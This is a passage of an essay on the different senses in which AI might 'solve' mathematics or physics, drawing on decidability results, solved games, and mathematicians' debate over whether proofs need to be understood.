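Five days is too short for much of the best research. Litt told Epoch AI about a problem he first heard in a talk in 2016 and solved in 2024, using a result that other mathematicians proved only in 2023. No five-day task could test whether a system can keep a question in mind for years and notice when a new result makes it solvable. The short limit probably favours AI, since people overtook AI on the AI-engineering tasks when they had more time.

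People also supply all the questions. Litt (2026) says in *A beginning for mathematics* that AI is arguably still worse than people at building theories, asking questions and explaining. The logs might include some of this work, but probably only in small pieces. A new theory can take years to build, and its value may not be clear to referees 90 days later. The organisers could add a separate test in which people and AI each propose conjectures and other mathematicians choose which to work on. This would still measure only how promising the conjectures look now.

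Every task has equal weight in the score, so proving the Riemann hypothesis would count as much as proving a routine lemma. Equal weighting is right for a test of ordinary professional work, but a system could fail the test and still change mathematics more than any professional.

Litt's deeper objection to measuring mathematics by theorems is that a computer could list proofs forever without understanding any of them. He concludes that proving theorems is an incomplete measure of what mathematicians value, which includes human understanding and training new mathematicians. Referees can judge whether a solution is correct and clear, but they can't tell from it whether its author could help a confused student.

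In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose that universities rely more on talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring when they hire mathematicians, because papers alone are no longer decisive evidence of ability. Examiners could also test an AI system orally, by asking it to defend a proof or adapt the proof to a changed problem. This would give them a better view of its understanding, but they would probably recognise the AI within minutes, so the judging would no longer be blind.

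The ban on AI for the human group may also make the comparison less relevant over time. If most mathematicians work with AI, a department deciding between hiring a person and buying computing time would want to know how the system compares with a specialist who uses AI. Adding a third group of such specialists could provide that comparison, but it would take another 600 working days.

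## What it would mean to solve a field

People would have good reason to call an AI professional-level if it passed a test like that one. Some go further and predict that AI will soon "solve" mathematics or physics. They could mean that there will be a method for answering every question in the field, that someone will have answered all the questions now open, that machines will do the work better than any person, or that people will finally understand the subject. A field can be solved in one of these senses but not the others.

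### A method for every question

The Polish logician Alfred Tarski found a method of this kind for elementary geometry around 1930 and published it in 1948. It covers statements about points, lines and circles that you can write with coordinates, using addition, multiplication, "less than", "for every" and "there is". In a finite number of steps, it determines whether any such statement is true or false.

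The method removes "there is" and "for every" one at a time. For example, take the statement that for every number b there is a number x with x² + bx − 1 = 0. A quadratic equation x² + bx + c = 0 has a solution exactly when b² − 4c is at least zero, so you can replace "there is a number x with x² + bx − 1 = 0" with b² + 4 ≥ 0, which does not mention x. This holds for every b because squares are never negative, so the original statement is true. Tarski showed how to make such replacements for any combination of polynomial equations and inequalities.

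In this sense Tarski solved elementary geometry almost a century ago, yet geometers still have plenty to do. His method can find the largest possible number of unit distances among 10 points, or any other fixed number, if you have enough time. But the unit distance conjecture is about how that largest number grows as you add points, and Tarski's language cannot express statements that cover all whole numbers at once.

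No method can decide every statement about whole numbers that uses both addition and multiplication. Klainerman (2026) recounts in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that David Hilbert asked for a procedure to determine whether any given statement in basic logic is provable. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such procedure exists.

Turing's argument is easiest to see with the halting problem. If a program H could always tell whether another program will stop, you could write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop if it read its own text. D then does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if the prediction is "runs forever". When D reads its own text, H predicts what D itself will do, and D does the opposite. H's prediction is therefore wrong, so H cannot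 exist.

You can encode the steps of a computer program as whole numbers, which turns "this program stops" into a statement of arithmetic. A method that could decide every statement of arithmetic would therefore solve the halting problem.

Kurt Gödel had already shown in 1931 that any consistent list of axioms that a program can generate, and that includes enough arithmetic, can neither prove nor disprove some statements. Turing's result helps explain why. If such a list of true axioms settled every statement, a program could search through all possible proofs until it found one for the statement or for its negation, which would be the method Turing proved impossible.

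These limits apply to people as well as to AI, and they don't mean that any particular famous conjecture is impossible to settle. Klainerman, a mathematician at Princeton University, points out that AI can greatly speed up the search for proofs by suggesting promising approaches, but that there will still be no procedure guaranteed to settle every problem.

Arithmetic becomes decidable again if you give up multiplication. Mojżesz Presburger, a student of Tarski's, found a method in 1929 for deciding statements that use only addition, such as "every whole number is equal to y + y or y + y + 1 for some y". But Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that any such method must sometimes take at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps on a statement of length n, where c is a fixed positive number. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputers, would need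 about 18 seconds for that many steps if cn is 6, and about 11 trillion years if cn is 7.

That is the worst case. The statements programmers need to decide are usually much easier, so they routinely use Presburger arithmetic to check software. Whether a decidable field is solved in practice therefore depends on which questions people ask and how long they can wait, which is why Runge's horizon includes a computing budget.

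### Every open question answered

Another meaning of "solved" is that someone has answered every question that was open on a certain date. This definition needs a rule for what counts as an answer. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no size of infinity lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the points on a line. Gödel showed in 1940 that the standard axioms, if consistent, can't disprove it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they can't prove it either. Many mathematicians count these results as an answer, but some are still looking for new axioms that would settle the hypothesis.

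A dated list of open problems could eventually run out. Bloom's site had 652 unsolved Erdős problems in September 2026, and since Erdős is dead, the site can add only questions he already asked. But a whole field keeps gaining problems, because answers lead to new questions.

The unit distance problem is a simple example. Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved in 1984 that n points can't have more than about n^(4/3) unit distances. Most people expected the true exponent to be 1 until the disproof of Erdős's conjecture showed that it's slightly larger. That raises the question of where it lies between 1 and 4/3.

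Some questions can't be asked until somebody invents the right concept. Klainerman contrasts two nineteenth-century mathematicians, Niels Henrik Abel and Évariste Galois. Abel proved that no general formula using ordinary arithmetic and roots can solve equations of degree five or higher. This settled whether such a formula exists, and mathematicians have mostly forgotten his proof. Galois then studied the symmetries of an equation's solutions to explain which equations can be solved with arithmetic and roots. His theory transformed algebra, and people are still working on the questions it made possible. One of these, the search for a polynomial with M₂₃ symmetry, is in Epoch AI's collection.

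Questions also come from outside mathematics. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, told Quanta Magazine he was thrilled that it had been solved. Klainerman thinks we learn little about real fluids from the solution, because the flows constructed in it are very complicated and probably unstable. He would rather know whether fluids stay smooth from all but a few exceptional starting conditions. That question remains open, and he considers it far beyond both people and AI at present.

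Answering questions faster may not finish a field, because answers raise new questions. Suppose each answer raises r new questions worth asking, on average. If r is less than 1, a list of N questions runs out after about N ÷ (1 − r) answers. A list of 652 would take about 1,304 answers if r were 0.5, and 6,520 if it were 0.9. If r is 1 or more, you can't expect the list to run out, however quickly AI works through it.

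A small area could still run short of questions that people want to work on. Klainerman reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist who studies the mathematics of statistical physics, said OpenAI's October release had "annihilated" his field. Klainerman also rejects Jacob Tsimerman's description of mathematics as a closed system, arguing that it looks closed only to someone who thinks its purpose is to settle famous problems in established areas.

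### Machines that outdo everyone

Chess programs have been better than the best human players for decades, but nobody has solved chess. A *weak solution* to a game is a strategy that guarantees each side its best possible result from the starting position. A *strong solution* gives the best move from every legal position. Noughts and crosses has a strong solution simple enough for a child to learn.

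Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta published a weak solution of checkers in 2007. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. The team worked out the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the start until enough lines of play reached those positions to prove that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The work took 18 years, with dozens of computers running at times. Their program, Chinook, had already won a world championship title in 1994, so it was better than its human rivals 13 years before the team solved the game.

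Chess has far more positions than checkers, probably over 10⁴⁴. Programmers have built databases that give perfect play when seven or fewer pieces are on the board. Most experts think the full game is a draw, but no one has proved it. Even a solution may explain little. Some forced wins in the databases take more than 500 moves, and even grandmasters can't see the purpose of most of the moves.

If AI came to dominate mathematics in this way, in every branch it would solve more problems than the best specialists, but it would still fail at many. Mathematics still could not be completely solved the way a game can be, because a game has a finite number of positions while mathematics has infinitely many statements. In July, Tsimerman told the International Congress of Mathematicians that within a few years AI would become superhuman at conjectures and definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman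 calls this prediction irresponsible, partly because it discourages young mathematicians.

Tsimerman may turn out to be right, but the evidence so far is mostly about proofs and counterexamples. Nobody has yet compared AI with the best specialists in every branch under the same conditions.

*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) describes a more demanding test suggested by Peter Sarnak, a number theorist at Princeton. The test is named after AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Sarnak would give a theorem-proving system no outside data or theory, then ask it whether the Ramanujan conjecture is true. Srinivasa Ramanujan made this conjecture, about a sequence of whole numbers, in 1916, and Pierre Deligne finished proving it in the 1970s using theories that others had spent decades building. Sarnak expects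 the system to fail. If it passed, he says, we could know that important statements were true without understanding why.

### People who understand the field

The geometer and Fields medallist William Thurston thought that the point of mathematics was understanding. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, notes that Thurston opened a 1994 essay by asking how mathematicians advance human understanding rather than how they prove theorems. Tao quotes Thurston's answer that the measure of success is whether mathematicians' work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math".

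Thurston explains that people can understand even a simple idea in several ways. The derivative of x² at 3 is 6. You can get this from a rule for manipulating symbols, or see it as the slope of a curve or as a speed. You can also use it to estimate 3.01² as 9 + 6 × 0.01, or 9.06 (the exact value is 9.0601). Someone who knows only the symbolic rule can give the right answer but may not recognise a derivative in an unfamiliar problem.

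Thurston had also seen how one person's rapid progress can drive others out of a field. In the 1970s he proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the subject because he was "cleaning it out". He thought plenty of interesting questions remained. But his papers were hard for outsiders to follow, and he had given people finished theorems when they also wanted to understand the subject for themselves. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining how he thought, and many others joined in.

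#### Tao's five goals

Tao starts with the obvious goal for problem solving and adds a requirement each time he finds a way for it to go wrong:

1. Solve as many unsolved problems as possible.
2. Verify that the solutions are correct.
3. Communicate them clearly, so that other mathematicians can understand them.
4. Have the mathematical community digest and accept them.
5. Incorporate them into the definitive theory of the field.

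A false proof can meet the first goal, and Tao says that mathematicians with public email addresses receive a steady stream of them. A correct proof can meet the second even if nobody understands it, and a clearly written one can meet the third even if other mathematicians ignore it. The fifth goal takes the longest to reach and is, in Tao's view, the most valuable. At this stage mathematicians find the natural setting for a theorem, replace its first proof with the right one and teach it to students. Galois's theory reached this stage, unlike Abel's original proof.

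By this standard, the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis has reached the second goal. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture has gone further, because mathematicians quickly explained and extended it. Tao suggests that authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He also suggests that mathematicians should regard a proof nobody can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

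Like Bessis, Tao expects AI to weaken the link between solving hard problems and other kinds of progress. He cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

#### A library of every proof

Daniel Litt has imagined a library that contains every proof. Finding anything useful in it would be hopeless without a catalogue. With only 100 different symbols, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 symbols, and hardly any of them prove anything.

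Now suppose the library has a perfect catalogue, so you can type in any statement and get its proof. No program could produce this catalogue, because a failed search would mean that the statement was unprovable, and Church and Turing showed that no program can always determine that. But even with the catalogue, you would still have to decide which statements to look up. You could use it to confirm that Abel's theorem was true, but you wouldn't learn that studying the symmetries of the roots was a good idea unless you already knew enough to ask.

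#### The Fields medallists' letter

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 Fields medallists published an open letter making a similar argument. Tao, who signed it, posted it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that the signatories range from Deligne, who won the medal in 1978, to Yu Deng, a 2026 winner.

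The letter calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. The signatories warn that mass-producing true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground", according to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*. They also say that new ideas from AI would never become "fully alive" without mathematicians willing to develop them. Companies, they add, announce solutions too hastily to write them up properly or cite earlier work. Truthout's *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations That Suit Them* stresses that these complaints are about companies' behavior, not the technology itself.

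Timothy Gowers agrees with much of the letter and gives an example of what people can learn from a problem they don't solve. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He looked at the differences between consecutive cubes, then at the differences between those differences:

- cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- first differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
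- second differences: 12, 18, 24
- third differences: 6, 6

He discovered that if you start with the nth powers and keep taking differences between consecutive terms, you always end up with n! repeated (here, 3! = 6). This didn't prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but it helped him understand polynomials when he studied them later.

Gowers was working on the case of cubes, not knowing that Leonhard Euler had settled it about 200 years earlier. His story also suggests that a solved problem can still be good to learn from, at least for someone who doesn't look up the answer. This is less reassuring for a PhD student, who needs a new result for a thesis.

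### The case for results that nobody understands

Gowers chose not to sign the letter because he doesn't think understanding has to be the main aim. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means to that end, while others feel the opposite. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having people across this range, and he counts his own attitude among those the letter seems to call wrong.

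In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (2026), the computational biologist Lior Pachter questions whether mathematicians live up to the letter. He argues that they would treat students and ideas with more care if understanding were really their primary goal. He also points out that the signatories complain about rushed announcements but admit that they had no time to consult more widely about their own. This may be a fair criticism of mathematicians, but understanding can still be a worthwhile goal even if they fall short of it.

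A stronger objection is that many results are useful even if nobody reads the proofs. A computer-checked proof that an aircraft's control software can't crash protects the passengers whether or not anyone understands it. A player who follows the checkers database won't lose, even with no idea why its moves work. Klainerman says that physicists and engineers rarely concern themselves with proofs or even the precise statements of theorems.

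The mathematician Henry Cohn replies in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that you can't separate usefulness from understanding, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. This argument is persuasive for new questions. Klainerman also says that physicists and engineers use the concepts, equations and methods of mathematical theories, which somebody had to develop. But Cohn's argument is weaker when the question is already exact. For example, an airline that wants to know whether its software can crash can use a yes-or-no answer immediately.

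AI may also be able to do the explaining. Tao expects it to become considerably better at writing up proofs, and Klainerman already uses it to explain papers. Thurston thought that mathematicians usually pass on ideas much more efficiently in conversation than in papers. Gamburd recounts that Tristan Buckmaster explained the main ideas of his work on fluid equations to Tao in a half-hour phone call. A system that could hold such a conversation with anyone, at any time, might do more for human understanding than most human authors.

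Tao worries that AI explanations could become too smooth. When human authors struggle with a step, they often leave signs of it, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, so readers know to slow down. Tao learned a lot by struggling through difficult papers by the mathematician Jean Bourgain. Developers could probably train a system to point out the hard steps, though. Records of its work might also include the dead ends that human authors leave out, but companies currently keep most of those records private.

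People still have to understand the explanations. If a specialist needed two weeks to understand each of the 372 families of results in OpenAI's October release, one person would need more than 14 years to get through them all. A hundred specialists could finish in under eight weeks, but they would fall behind if a release of that size came out every month.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks people will catch up. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before, and that a "village of mathematicians" could interpret what AI produces. He compares this to the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof spread over thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. The complete proof in Klainerman's own work on black holes is similarly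 long, at well over 2,000 pages, and Klainerman can think of no more important goal than finding a shorter one.

The history of Galois's main paper gives Nguyen some support. Siméon Denis Poisson reviewed it in 1831 and couldn't follow it. Joseph Liouville published it in 1846, and it later became standard material for students.

Gamburd is less optimistic. He distinguishes proofs that nobody has read from proofs that nobody could read in a lifetime, and expects AI to produce the second kind before long. He blames the way developers train it, because they reward any proof that passes a proof checker, however hard it is to follow. Developers could change that by also rewarding short or readable proofs. But some true statements may have no short proof, and if AI proves one of those, better training won't make the proof easy to understand.

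The objections show that a result can be worth having before anyone understands it, and that proofs no one can read today may become readable later. These are good reasons to publish such results. But on Thurston's view, a field isn't solved until people have understood the work.

### Physics: the laws and what follows from them

Even a final theory of physics, a single set of laws governing every particle and force, would leave most of the subject unexplained. Physicists sometimes describe such a theory as the end of their subject, but they don't have one yet because they haven't found an accepted way to combine gravity with quantum theory.

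Horace Lamb, who wrote the standard textbook on fluids, said in 1932 that when he died and went to Heaven he hoped for enlightenment on two matters, quantum electrodynamics and turbulence. In Gamburd's retelling, Lamb was optimistic only about the first. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, needed new laws, and physicists had largely worked them out by about 1950. The equations for fluids had been known since the 1840s, but nobody had a satisfactory account of how turbulence follows from them, and physicists still don't have one.

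In his 1972 article "More Is Different", the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but argued that knowing those laws doesn't let you reconstruct the universe from them. Large collections of particles behave in new ways, and scientists need new concepts to describe that behavior.

One of Anderson's examples starts with ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule with one nitrogen atom and three hydrogen atoms. It turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second, so on average it favours neither orientation, as the symmetrical laws of quantum mechanics would suggest. A sugar molecule can also exist in two mirror-image forms, but it is much larger and practically never switches between them. Living things make only one form. The laws are the same for both forms, so you couldn't predict from the laws alone which one a plant would contain.

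The amount of calculation is also a problem. A general quantum state of n particles, each with two possible states, takes 2ⁿ numbers to describe. For 300 particles, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists therefore need good approximations, which can take a long time to find. They had the basic equations of quantum mechanics by the late 1920s but took until 1957 to explain ordinary superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when very cold.

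For some kinds of question, no general method can exist. In 2015, Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no procedure can determine, for every idealised material of infinite size, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy and the next. Even complete knowledge of the laws therefore wouldn't provide a method for answering every question of this kind. Whether Yang–Mills theory has a mass gap is one such question, though the 2015 result doesn't make that particular problem unsolvable.

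An AI system might discover a final theory of physics without being able to explain turbulence. Another might predict turbulence very well from data without finding any new law, much as AlphaFold predicts protein shapes without deriving them from quantum mechanics. Anyone who claims that AI will solve physics should specify which of these they mean.

The table shows what would satisfy each meaning of "solved".

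| Meaning | What observation would show it | Satisfied in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| A method decides every question | A proof that the method always finishes with the right answer | Yes for elementary geometry; impossible for whole-number arithmetic |
| The method is practicable | It answers every question up to a stated length within a stated time | For many everyday questions in Presburger arithmetic, but not the worst cases |
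| Every question on a dated list has an answer | A checked proof, disproof or proof of undecidability for each one | No for the Millennium problems or the Erdős list |
| No worthwhile questions remain | Specialists search for years and can't find a new question worth asking | No |
| Machines outdo all people | They beat the best specialists in every branch under the same conditions | Yes in chess; not shown in mathematics or physics |
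| A game has a weak solution | A proven best strategy from the starting position | Yes for checkers; no for chess |
| A game has a strong solution | A proven best move from every legal position | No for checkers or chess |
| People understand the field | Specialists can explain and reuse its main results, and textbooks include them | In some mature areas; not yet for the Riemann proof |
| Physics has a final theory | One consistent theory covers all known forces and passes every experimental test | No |
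| Physicists can derive what follows from the laws | They predict how complex systems behave from the laws, and experiments agree | Only for some systems |
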